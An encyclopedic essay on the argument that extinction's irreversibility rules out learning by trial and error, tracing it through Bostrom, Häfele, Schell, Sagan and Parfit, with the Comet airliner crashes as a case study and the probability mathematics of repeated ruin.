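# The irreversibility of extinction as an argument against trial and error

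## What trial and error requires, and why Bostrom ruled it out

The irreversibility argument belongs to the study of existential risks, which are disasters that would end humanity or ruin its prospects for good. People have made most dangerous things safer by trial and error, which means acting, suffering failures and correcting their causes. Proponents of the argument hold that this method is useless against human extinction, because nobody would remain to correct anything. Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit wrote about the finality of extinction in the 1980s, but the standard statement of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 applied it to dangers including nuclear war, asteroid impacts, engineered viruses and a badly programmed superintelligence. He concluded that humanity has to rely on foresight, working out beforehand what could go wrong and paying to prevent it.

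### The Comet crashes

Commercial aviation is an example of people learning from disaster. The de Havilland Comet, the first pressurised jet airliner in civil service, began carrying passengers in May 1952. Three Comets then broke up in the air: near Calcutta in May 1953, off Elba in January 1954 and off Naples that April. All 99 people aboard died.

After the Elba crash, the makers modified the Comet to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested", according to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. They guarded against gusts, engine fires, failing turbine blades and wing fatigue, but nobody thought of fatigue in the fuselage. The Comets went back into service on 23 March 1954, and the Naples aircraft broke up sixteen days later.

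Investigators found the fault only after that. They sank a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure of repeated flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and after another 1,830 simulated ones its cabin split at the corner of a squarish hatch window. Searchers used the result to work out where the matching piece of the Elba aircraft must have fallen, recovered it within hours, and found signs of metal fatigue on it. The Comet returned to airline service four years later in a new version, the Comet 4.

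This history contains the three things that trial and error needs. Someone has to survive the failure. Everyone on the three aircraft died, but engineers and officials on the ground could learn from the crashes. The survivors also need a way to notice the failure and explain it. The January modifications were guesses, and they failed. The Naples wreck lay under some 3,300 feet of water and yielded almost nothing, so investigators had to use the Elba wreckage to explain both crashes. The official cause of the Calcutta crash is still the thunderstorm. According to *Accident Investigation*, a fact sheet from the UN aviation agency ICAO, a state that investigates a crash must publish its final report, within twelve months if possible.

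Finally, trial and error requires another try, similar enough to the last for its lessons to apply. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that tests alone could never have made jetliners as reliable as they are. To prove that a part fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it without a failure for more than 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead change their designs slowly, fly them in great numbers and study each crash for lessons that still apply to the next model. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, differed so much from the usual design that many of those lessons no longer applied. It made about 50,000 flights and crashed once, a record Downer estimates to be an order of magnitude worse than that of ordinary jetliners. One crash is weak evidence for a crash rate, but it is consistent with his account.

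### Bostrom's grid and his verdict

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people a disaster would affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly it would affect each of them. (Probability is a third dimension, which he leaves off the diagram.) An endurable disaster is one that its victims can recover from or find ways of coping with. A terminal one either kills them or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of the life they hoped for. The two scales make six cells, and Bostrom puts an example in five of them:

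| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |

Bostrom defines existential risk, marked by the X, as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He excludes some very bad outcomes, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or even a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

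The right-hand column, read from the bottom up, shows why scope matters so much to learning. A fatal accident is terminal for the person who dies, and genocide can be terminal for a people, but in both cases other people are left to study how it happened. After a disaster that destroys everyone, no one is left to learn from it.

Bostrom argues that humanity's habits of dealing with danger grew out of hazards that struck many times, such as predators, epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents. With existential risks, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He therefore calls the reactive approach, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", unworkable. He wants a proactive approach instead, which requires the foresight to anticipate new kinds of threat and the willingness to act decisively against them and bear the moral and economic costs.

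Preventive action can require large sacrifices. Later in the paper, Bostrom imagines a country that insists on developing a technology capable of destroying the biosphere and refuses all regulation. He argues that if persuasion fails, other states should be ready to use force against it without waiting for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration "might itself be the end".

### The argument in steps

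Bostrom states his case in a few sentences and leaves most of the reasoning to the reader. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Trial and error can reduce a risk only if someone survives the failure, can notice and explain it, and has another try to which the lesson applies.
2. An existential disaster either kills everyone or leaves survivors whose prospects are permanently and drastically worse.
3. If it kills everyone, nobody is left to explain the failure or to try again.
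4. If it leaves survivors, they may be able to explain the failure, but no later try can win back what they lost.
5. So nobody can reduce an existential risk by suffering the disaster and then correcting its cause.
6. Lesser failures and safe tests cannot teach enough to make up for this.
7. So anyone who wants to reduce an existential risk has to rely on foresight.

The first five steps are hard to dispute, since they follow almost entirely from the meaning of the words. Bostrom never states step 6, but the conclusion does not follow without it. His sentence about having no opportunity to learn from errors is plainly true if "errors" means existential disasters, but it is a much stronger claim, and may be false for some dangers, if the word covers every mistake people might make on the way to one.

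Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people have experience of smaller meteor impacts, which helps them estimate how often a species-destroying impact will occur. But he adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Whether a smaller event can substitute for the missing precedent depends on transfer, the degree to which lessons from safe tests or lesser failures hold in conditions where failure would be terminal.

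The Comet can be used as evidence for either side. A test with nobody aboard did find the fault. But de Havilland had run its own fatigue test in 1953, and that fuselage lasted 16,000 simulated flights, when those in service could withstand only about 1,000. The company had tested a fuselage that it had earlier pressurized to twice the normal level. According to the FAA, this overload had changed the metal at the window corners, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet carrying passengers. "Every test is to some extent a compromise", wrote the court of inquiry in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), and it accepted that de Havilland understood this. But the company and other experts wrongly believed that a cabin undamaged by double pressure would not fail from fatigue in service, and nobody re-examined that theory until the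 crashes. A safe test can therefore teach a great deal, but it can also mislead careful people until a real failure exposes their mistake. Which is more likely depends on the particular existential risk, so the general argument cannot settle it.

Another weakness of the argument is that none of its seven steps bears on how likely any disaster is. Bostrom counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could have learned from igniting it, but he adds that physicists now know this was impossible. He does say that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he calls this his subjective opinion and bases it on other grounds, chiefly a survey of particular technologies.

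The irreversibility argument supports the claim that suffering the disaster will not reduce the risk, whatever that risk is at the outset. This is weaker than the claim that the initial risk is high, though the two are easy to confuse because so many technologies started out badly. There were 51 fatal commercial aeroplane accidents in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown, according to Downer (2017), in *Book Review*. The risk then fell decade after decade as the people who built and ran airliners learned from their mistakes. Applying the 1929 accident rate to another danger assumes that first attempts at it tend to go as badly as early flying did, which needs evidence of its own.

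### Two kinds of irreversible loss

Steps 3 and 4 describe different situations. Extinction leaves no one to learn, so all three requirements fail at once. When people survive a permanent loss, many of them may understand what went wrong, but they have no use for that knowledge. For example, Bostrom counts a lifetime prison sentence as a terminal outcome for a single person, and the prisoner may know exactly which decision put him there.

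Bostrom describes several disasters of this second sort that could happen to humanity as a whole. Civilisation might collapse after people had used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach, and a primitive society might then never recover, even with some record of how its ancestors had failed. Bostrom grants that good records would make recovery easier. A world government might come to power on a mistaken creed and use surveillance or mind control to make itself immune to revolt, even if its subjects could see the mistake every day. Some losses might also arrive long after the decision that caused them. Bostrom considers a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are competing for, and suspects that such a race might be impossible to stop once it had begun. People could then recognise the error while they were still prosperous, but too late to prevent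 the loss.

A proponent does not have to prove that extinction is permanent, but the permanence of a disaster that people survive is a prediction, and it can be wrong. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom conceded that one might expect civilisation to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, perhaps following a nuclear war, and that anyone who thinks otherwise must explain why it would not. If it did rebuild, the collapse would have been endurable, however terrible, and the survivors' descendants could apply its lessons.

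Bostrom also considers a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers. For this pattern to last, its cause would have to be strong enough to bring civilisation down each time but too weak to kill everyone, and it would have to recur despite each new civilisation's efforts to learn from earlier failures. Bostrom thinks the pattern is less likely to continue the more cycles one supposes. It could end in lasting progress, or in a collapse without recovery and perhaps extinction. Until such a final collapse, people can try again after each failure, so trial and error has some chance of working.

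Even extinction might not be final, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years or so and another intelligent species might evolve. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously but thinks it very far from certain. Many of the disasters that would kill all humans would also kill the great apes and our other close relatives, which makes a second evolution of intelligence less likely. A new species might also lack the qualities that people value in their own.

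Suppose the newcomers did appear and dug up enough traces to work out what had killed us. They would be like the engineers at the water tank, studying a wreck whose passengers were all dead. The lesson might save them, but it could not lower the risk that humans had faced or give any human another try. Someone who cares only that Earth has intelligent life, human or not, could regard human extinction as a local disaster that others might learn from. Even on that view, nobody deciding what risks to take now could count on the newcomers ever existing.

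## Where the argument came from: Schell, Sagan, Parfit and reactor safety

Bostrom named no source for his claim that trial and error cannot work against existential risks, but the idea had been in print for nearly thirty years. Wolf Häfele, a German physicist who designed reactors, applied it to nuclear power in 1973. The journalist Jonathan Schell and the astronomer Carl Sagan applied it to nuclear war in the 1980s, though the three did not all mean the same thing by it. Häfele thought that no country could accept the accidents it would have to learn from. Schell thought that nobody could find out in advance how large a war would have to be to kill everyone. Sagan came closest to Bostrom's version, in which the disaster leaves no chance to apply its lessons. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a different argument in 1984, that extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed almost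 everyone.

### Häfele on nuclear reactors

By the early 1970s, people in several countries were objecting to nuclear power at public hearings, which surprised the engineers who had spent years promoting it. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, published in *Minerva* in July 1974, Häfele (1973) argued that the disputes about safety never seemed to end because engineers could no longer settle them by trial and error, as they normally would.

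An engineer who designs a control rod, which slides into a reactor to slow the nuclear reaction, understands the relevant physics well enough but cannot completely know the condition of a particular rod in a particular reactor on a particular day. According to Häfele, the risk lies in these details. Engineers traditionally dealt with them by trial and error, learning from experience to make better and safer machines. Häfele rules this out for reactors because the consequences would spread too far. "Every country is too small for that", he writes, and eventually even the globe would be too small.

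Engineers can still test a reactor's parts, such as the pressure vessel, the pumps and the control rods. But the parts may interact in ways nobody foresaw, so engineers want to test larger and larger units, and ideally the whole plant. Häfele argues that the larger the test, the more its result depends on the circumstances of that one occasion, until it shows only that a certain device worked at a certain place and time. He calls the most extreme of these tests "happenings". This is an early version of step 6 in the argument above, the claim that safe tests cannot make up for the lack of a real disaster to learn from. Häfele gives a reason for this claim, which Bostrom does not.

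The reason is good but does not cover every case. Engineers learn more from a large test when it shows why a machine failed or survived, as well as whether it did. The Comet investigators tested a complete fuselage, and their result applied to the whole fleet because they could see how the metal had failed. Häfele allows for something like this when he reports the view that only extensive instruments could justify testing a whole reactor.

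Backup systems can reduce the calculated chance of an accident below any chosen figure, but never to zero. Häfele considers failure rates between one in a thousand and one in ten million a year. At the lower rate, a single reactor would run for ten million years, on average, before it failed, so nobody could confirm the figure by waiting. Downer found the same difficulty with aeroplane parts, but the makers of jetliners could learn from crashes, a remedy Häfele thinks the nuclear industry must do without. Häfele coined "hypotheticality" for the resulting condition, in which people have to argue about dangers that they can never fully check against experience.

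Häfele also describes a case in which trial and error fails even though almost everyone survives. Two American critics, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, had calculated that there would be about 30,000 extra cancers if every American received the maximum dose of radiation that regulations then allowed, 0.17 rem a year. To illustrate their reasoning with different medical data, Häfele multiplies a rate of 120 cancers per million people per rem by the dose and by a population of 200 million, and gets about 4,000. Cutting the dose to 0.005 rem, as regulators later did, reduces the figure to 120. But the experiments behind the rate used doses of 50 rem or more, about ten thousand times higher, and Americans were already developing 300,000 cancers a year from all causes. If the 120 cases occurred, no one could distinguish them from the rest, so people could keep trying but could not tell whether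 their last attempt had failed.

Häfele thought that nuclear power was only the first of many such problems. Solar collectors on the scale he thought the world might need would cover about twenty times the area of West Germany and could disturb rainfall and climate, and no experiment could show beforehand whether they would. He saw a similar problem in war, because armies had always perfected new weapons by using them, but a nuclear war would leave no isolated areas in which to learn.

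For reactors, at least, Häfele's claim is weaker than Bostrom's. Häfele held that people should not learn reactor safety from accidents, while Bostrom argues that people could not learn from existential disasters even if they were willing to accept the harm. The two positions are compatible. A reactor accident leaves plenty of people to investigate it and other reactors to improve, and Bostrom lists Chernobyl, along with the chemical disaster at Bhopal, among the kinds of hazard that taught people how to deal with risk.

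Häfele still thought that nuclear power's promise of almost unlimited energy might justify the remaining risk, provided that people compared that risk with those of everyday life and of other large energy sources. He proposed replacing trial and error with formal debate, modelled on American licensing hearings, in which opponents challenge a design over several rounds before anyone builds it. He says that he and other designers had tried to reach the same conclusions beforehand through hard thinking and private consultation, but that this did not work as well. Häfele's is a foresight approach, though a much more permissive one than Bostrom's. Its weakness is that a hearing can only deal with dangers that someone in the room has thought of, and the Comet's makers had guarded against every danger they could imagine.

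### Schell and the only Earth

In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) asked whether a nuclear war could kill everyone, which was then an open question. He cites a 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which estimated that a war fought with 10,000 megatons of explosives would destroy 30 to 70 per cent of the ozone layer over the Northern Hemisphere and 20 to 40 per cent over the Southern. Research might narrow these ranges, but Schell believed that some of the uncertainty would never go away, because the only conclusive way to find out how many bombs it takes to exterminate humanity is to set them off, and there are no "spare earths" to try them on.

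He compares this with the uncertainty principle in physics, which he takes to mean that observers cannot measure a particle without disturbing it. With extinction, the experiment might instead destroy the observers. He writes that nobody will ever be able to announce how many megatons it takes to cause extinction.

Schell anticipates the reply that scientists could experiment on a substitute for the Earth. Medical researchers who may not risk human lives can experiment on animals, but astronomers know of no other planet with life on it. Scientists can run experiments in one part of the Earth, but these leave out that part's connections to everything else. A single cell is fairly predictable because billions like it have behaved in the same way. Predicting how the Earth would respond to a nuclear war is more like working out the whole of medicine from one patient.

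Schell supports this with the history of nuclear testing, which had repeatedly surprised the experts. In 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and fallout reached Marshall Islanders and American servicemen at distances the test's designers had thought safe. No one noticed the danger to the ozone layer until the 1970s, when the physicists Henry Foley and Malvin Ruderman found it while checking whether past bomb tests could show how exhaust from supersonic aircraft would affect the stratosphere. Schell concludes that more surprises probably lie ahead.

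That is a fair conclusion, but in both cases people learned about nuclear war without fighting one. The Bikini test harmed people, and the whole world learned about fallout from it. No single discovery of this sort can show what all the effects would do together, and Schell's argument is strongest on that point.

Schell's reasoning is weaker as an argument against trial and error in general, because it concerns only what a war would do. Even if people could never know how many megatons would be fatal, they could still learn from crises and false alarms how to make a war less likely. His reasoning therefore supports the part of step 6 about predicting the final disaster, but leaves open how much people can learn about preventing it.

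Later in the book Schell gives a moral reason for not finding out. He argues that the stake in extinction is, humanly speaking, infinite, and that a fraction of infinity is still infinite, so even a small risk of extinction is morally equal to a certainty. He says we have no right to gamble because if we lose, no one "will ever get another chance". This turns the third requirement of trial and error, that there be another chance, into a moral prohibition.

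But if every chance of an infinite loss counts the same, a risk of one in a trillion is as bad as one in two, and nobody has any reason to reduce the larger to the smaller. Nor can people use the rule to choose between policies, because every policy leaves some chance of extinction. Bostrom makes a related objection to "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst outcome. Nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, so the worst outcome of every action is extinction, and he jokes that people who followed maximin would start partying as if there were no tomorrow. He prefers to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster, which doesn't require treating any loss as infinite.

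Schell also distinguishes the deaths of billions of living people from the loss of future generations, though a nuclear extinction would involve both. He imagines a population that dies off naturally with no one to replace it, so that the species ends without anyone's life being shortened. He thinks the deaths of the living can make it hard to notice that the loss of future generations is a further loss.

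### Sagan on tests, stakes and learning

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983, Sagan described calculations suggesting that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and chill much of the Earth for months. He named Schell's book as one of the popular works that others had labelled disreputable for taking extinction seriously. He conceded to the sceptics that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about smaller matters, but pointed out that nobody can check the long-term effects of nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once".

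Together, these remarks pose a difficulty, because they mean that we need unusually good evidence but cannot have the best kind. Sagan therefore collected as much of the next best kind as he could. He and his colleagues worked through several dozen possible wars, varying the uncertain quantities within plausible limits. Other groups produced half a dozen calculations that agreed with theirs, and almost 100 scientists took part in a conference on the findings in April 1983. Such agreement adds support, but models can all share the same mistake, and Sagan says outright that the calculations cannot be an assured forecast.

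He sets a lower standard for acting on a prediction than for believing it. He argues that in so grave a matter, it is wise to consider the worst case unless its probability is extremely small. Sagan (1986) repeats an analogy with Russian roulette in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, a talk he had given the previous September. A man with a revolver at his temple does not need to know how many of the six chambers are loaded before deciding not to pull the trigger.

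The analogy is persuasive partly because putting down a revolver has no downside. Sagan wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their nuclear arsenals by more than 90 per cent, leaving too few weapons to cause a climatic catastrophe. People who believed that large arsenals kept the peace would have called such cuts dangerous in themselves. No one could safely test disarmament between superpowers either, so the impossibility of testing does not settle this dispute.

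In his 1983 article, Sagan also estimated how many people would never be born if humanity went extinct. Some people had argued that the death of everyone on Earth would be only about ten times worse than the death of several hundred million, and Sagan replied that they had left out future generations. He assumed a constant population, an average lifespan of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years for humanity, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 such lifetimes. With roughly five billion people alive at a time, this gives some 500 trillion future people, a million times as many as would die in a war that killed 500 million.

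The total depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise survive. If that were only 10,000 years, the same calculation would give 500 billion. The calculation also treats a life that never begins as the same kind of loss as a death, which many people would deny. Sagan does not rely on the number alone, and mentions culture, science and the efforts of past generations as other ways to measure the loss.

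Sagan's 1985 talk also makes a claim about learning from mistakes. He was discussing failures in the civilian space programme, which had plenty of money, talented people and every reason to avoid embarrassment. An Ariane rocket had recently blown up while the French president was watching. An earlier Soviet explosion had killed a marshal and several other leaders of the rocket programme. Sagan says that technical failures are unavoidable, especially when people have too little opportunity for testing, and that "there can only be one nuclear war". He adds that there will not be much opportunity to learn from experience. When the talk was printed, he added the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl disaster in a footnote. Only a year before Chernobyl, Soviet experts had put the chance of a meltdown at one in ten thousand a year.

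Sagan made very nearly the same claim as Bostrom, seventeen years earlier. He also gave a reason to expect the first attempt to go wrong, which the bare argument lacks. But because he picked his examples for being spectacular failures, they show only that able people with good incentives still have accidents, not how often a complicated system fails the first time it is used in earnest.

Sagan's statement that there can be only one nuclear war also needs qualifying. The United States used two nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, and much of what Schell and Sagan knew about the effects on people came from studies of the victims. In his 1983 article Sagan accepted that a war might destroy 10 or 20 cities without coming close to a climatic catastrophe. The survivors of such a war could learn a great deal from it. His statement holds for a war large enough to end civilisation or the species,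 the sort he mostly had in mind.

Sagan doubted that people would act even if they were warned. He recalled the town of St. Pierre on Martinique, where rumblings and falls of ash preceded the eruption of Mount Pelée in 1902. Some scientists urged an evacuation, but the authorities told everyone that there was nothing to worry about, and the volcano killed about 26,000 people. The scientists' warning met Bostrom's condition of foresight, but his other condition, the willingness to take decisive action and accept the sacrifices involved, was missing.

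### Parfit's three outcomes

In the concluding chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills all but 1 per cent of humanity and one that leaves nobody alive. Everyone can agree that the first war is worse than peace and that the second is worse still, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He expects most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that leaves 1 per cent alive, but he believes the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

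Parfit's main reason is that if some people survive, nearly all of human history may still be ahead of them, and extinction would prevent it. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years. He thinks that people with quite different values should accept this reason. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the enormous loss of happiness. Others care more about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they would regret losing the highest achievements of these kinds, which probably lie in the future.

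Parfit offers both reasons, which matters because he distrusted simple addition. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the same book, he compares fifty years of extremely good life with an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living. If we just add up the good in each day, the long life must eventually contain more. Parfit does not believe the long life would be better for him, and he rejects theories that imply it would. Someone who feels the same about whole populations might be unmoved by Sagan's 500 trillion future people and still mind very much that science and art had stopped.

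Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors would recover. If the remaining 1 per cent never did, most of the future he describes would be lost after either war, and both might count as existential disasters under Bostrom's definition.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked members of the British public to make a version of Parfit's comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a set of studies with 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States. In the plain version, fewer than a quarter of the British respondents agreed with him that the step from near-extinction to extinction was the greater one.

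In his discussion of the three outcomes, Parfit supplied a premise about value but said nothing about learning from error. The premises about value and learning do not depend on each other. After extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, whether or not anyone cares about future generations. And extinction could be as bad as Parfit believes even if people had excellent ways of learning to avoid it.

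The seven steps do not include the premise about value, and they leave open how much people should sacrifice for foresight. But Bostrom asks people to make large sacrifices, so he needs a view of how bad the disaster would be. Parfit's comparison provides one, as do Sagan's estimate and Schell's remarks on future generations, which appeared two years before Parfit's book.

### What Bostrom cited

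Bostrom's 2002 paper does not show that his argument descends from Häfele's. None of its 104 references is to Häfele, Schell, Sagan or Parfit. Bostrom cites no one in the passage on trial and error or when he mentions the possibility of nuclear winter. Where he says that counting future generations multiplies the harm, he cites two works on how economists should discount future benefits.

Bostrom clearly did use one writer on extinction, the philosopher John Leslie. He calls Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) excellent and thanks Leslie for comments on his own paper. But he cites the book on other matters, including the likelihood of nuclear war, the world's stock of plutonium and the ethics of human extinction. He also cites Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* on the dangers of molecular machines, a magazine article by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Nevil Shute's novel *On the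 Beach*, which Sagan had also mentioned. He does not credit any of them with the point about learning.

A missing citation doesn't prove that Bostrom had never read these authors. He knew Parfit's comparison by 2013, when he quoted it at length in a paper. He may have picked up the point about trial and error in conversation, or worked it out for himself, which would not have been hard. Writers seldom cite a source for something they think everybody knows, and Sagan was already remarking in 1985 that others had repeatedly said there could be only one nuclear war.

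Häfele had generalised the argument before Bostrom, extending it from reactors to climate, ecology and war. But Häfele had to argue that a reactor accident would spread too far, and Sagan had to argue that a nuclear war could be large enough to leave no second chance. Bostrom built the permanence of the loss into his definition, whatever the cause. This makes the claim much harder to deny, but we still need the older arguments to decide which dangers it covers. A war that destroyed twenty cities would probably fall outside the definition. Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, based on calculations that nobody could test.

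## The mathematics of tries that cannot be repeated

Suppose engineers need one working design, half of the possible designs fail, and nobody can tell beforehand which half. If the engineers can survive a failure, they can build one design, scrap it if it fails and pick another. They need two tries on average, and the chance that they still have no working design after ten tries is less than one in a thousand. If a failure would kill everyone, their chance of success is only one half, because they cannot try again after a failure.

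The gap widens as the problem gets harder. If only one design in ten works, engineers who survive their failures eventually succeed, after ten tries on average, while engineers whose first failure is final have a one-in-ten chance of success. These figures assume that people learn nothing from a failure except not to use that design again. The Comet investigators learned more than that, and anyone who can find out why a design failed should need fewer tries.

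Many dangers lie between these extremes, because only some failures would be terminal. Suppose that half of all designs fail, as before, but that people survive nine failures in ten. Each try then has a 50 per cent chance of success, a 5 per cent chance of ending everything and a 45 per cent chance of leading to another try. The chance of succeeding before a terminal failure is 50/55, or about 91 per cent. If only one failure in a hundred were terminal, the chance would be 99 per cent. Trial and error therefore helps a great deal even when some failures are terminal, though a 9 per cent chance of extinction is still a terrible risk to take for a working design.

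### What the news of a failure is worth

Decision theorists value information by how much it improves a choice. For people who don't mind risk, this is usually the expected gain in money from learning something before they choose, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, which credits the idea to work by Robert Schlaifer in 1959. For people who do mind risk, one common measure is the gain in expected utility, where utility means how good an outcome is for them. The standard formula is:

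Value of information = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[U(a) | s] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

*a* is a possible act, *s* is a piece of news that might arrive before the choice, P(s) is the probability of that news, and U is utility. E stands for the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The first half of the formula is the expected utility of choosing the best act after hearing the news, and the second half is the expected utility of choosing the best act without it. If no possible news would change the choice, the two halves are equal and the information is worth nothing.

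Suppose an engineer must choose between two designs and knows that exactly one works, but has no idea which. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. A guess is worth 1/2 on average. If a safe test identifies the working design, the engineer can expect 1, so the test result is worth 1/2.

The engineer could also learn which design is bad by building it and watching it fail. That information is valuable if someone can try again. After a terminal failure there is no *a* left to choose, so the information cannot improve a choice and its value is zero, however completely it explains the failure. People who survive a permanent loss may still find the information useful, but they cannot use it to recover what they lost.

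If a try that could have caused extinction succeeds, the survivors learn that the design works. As information, this is valuable only if they would otherwise have stopped using the design. If they intended to keep using it anyway, success doesn't change what they do, and after a failure nobody is left to act on the result.

### Repeating a risk

One success does not always end the danger. Countries with nuclear weapons, for example, run some risk of war every year that they keep them. If each try carries an independent chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 per cent, the chance of survival falls to one half after 69 tries and to about 37 per cent after 100. If p stays the same, the chance of survival approaches zero as the tries continue, however small p is.

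Multiplying a risk by the number of tries assumes that the tries are independent, but they may all share the same uncertainty. Suppose physicists think there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain kind of experiment always destroys the world, and a 99 per cent chance that it never does. The first experiment carries a 1 per cent risk, but if the world survives it, the next ninety-nine carry none. The chance of surviving all hundred is therefore 99 per cent.

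If each try carries a new risk, lasting survival is possible when the risks shrink fast enough. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the successive risks, none of which is a certainty. People have a positive chance of surviving for ever if and only if these risks have a finite sum. Since 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, where e is about 2.718, the chance of surviving the whole series is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks that remain after enough tries add up to less than one half. The chance that any of them brings ruin cannot exceed their sum, so people who get that far have a better than even chance of lasting for ever.

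Ruin is certain in the long run unless the risk per try falls fast enough. Suppose the risk on try k is 0.01/k, which is 1 per cent on the first try, then a half of 1 per cent, a third, a quarter and so on. These risks approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so ruin is still certain. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves each time, the risks add up to 2 per cent, and the total chance of ruin is no higher than that.

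| Risk on each try | Survival after 100 tries | After a million tries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/k on try k | 95% | 87% | 0 |
| 1%, halving each time | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the middle row, ruin is certain in the long run, but it would take roughly 10³⁰ tries for the chance of ruin to reach one half. At one try a second, that is far longer than the age of the universe. For any decision people actually face, a risk of 0.01/k is more like the halving risk than the constant one.

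*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) uses a model of this kind, with a starting probability of war and an annual reduction. Whatever the starting probability, the chance that war ever comes stays below 1 if the annual probability falls by the same proportion every year, but goes to 1 if it never falls. The paper stresses the importance of the rate of reduction. A risk that starts at 1 per cent a year adds up to a 63 per cent chance of war eventually if it shrinks by a hundredth of itself each year, but just under 10 per cent if it shrinks by a tenth.

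The model does not show how to achieve the reduction in risk. People who cannot study their own disasters the way airlines did have to learn from something else, and fast enough to keep the sum of the risks small.

### Taleb and colleagues on ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) bases a rule for public policy on the arithmetic of repeated risk. Under this rule, people who suspect that an action could do severe harm worldwide should not take it unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and whoever proposes the action must prove this. The rule applies only to harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. Taleb and colleagues would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross with wild plants. They would not apply the rule to small amounts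 of nuclear power, because they consider its dangers local and well studied, whereas Häfele had thought every country too small for reactor accidents.

They argue in part, as Bostrom had, that evidence of ruin arrives too late to be of use. They also answer the objection that nobody could cross a road under such a rule. They write that "local failure serves as information for improvement. Global failure does not." A pedestrian's death is local because it does not spread to everyone else, and it may even teach others to be careful.

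Someone who accepts a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept it the next time. If the risk is constant and independent each time, anyone who keeps accepting it will eventually be ruined. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, but this ignores how long ruin may take. A person who takes that one-in-ten-thousand risk a hundred times still has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. The arithmetic is a good reason to add up the risks in a whole series of decisions instead of excusing each one because it is small, though people may still find the total acceptable.

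Their other mathematical argument would apply even to a single try. They measure harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts. Ruin lasts for ever, so they count its harm as infinite, and any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. This is close to Schell's argument about an infinite stake, and it likewise gives people no reason to prefer a small chance of ruin to a large one. Taleb and colleagues do not hold to it themselves. They write that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ "is not quite worrisome", though by their own reasoning the expected harm is infinite in both cases.

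When the statistician Gelman (2015) discussed the paper on his blog, one reader objected that the benefits of an action might also last for ever. Gelman was sympathetic to the paper, because a disaster that strikes everyone at once differs from many separate accidents, but he distrusts arguments about who bears the burden of proof. Another reader argued that if the total good in all possible lives is finite, ruin only prevents further gains, and people can weigh it against benefits in the ordinary way.

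The neurologist Steven Novella replied to an early version of the paper in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014). He imagines an experiment that could give the world cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth, and he would go ahead with it. His choice is easy to defend if extinction is a finite loss, even a vast one. With Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means an average loss of 500 lives, and cheap power could well save more than that. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the average loss would be 50 billion lives, which is more than cheap power could justify.

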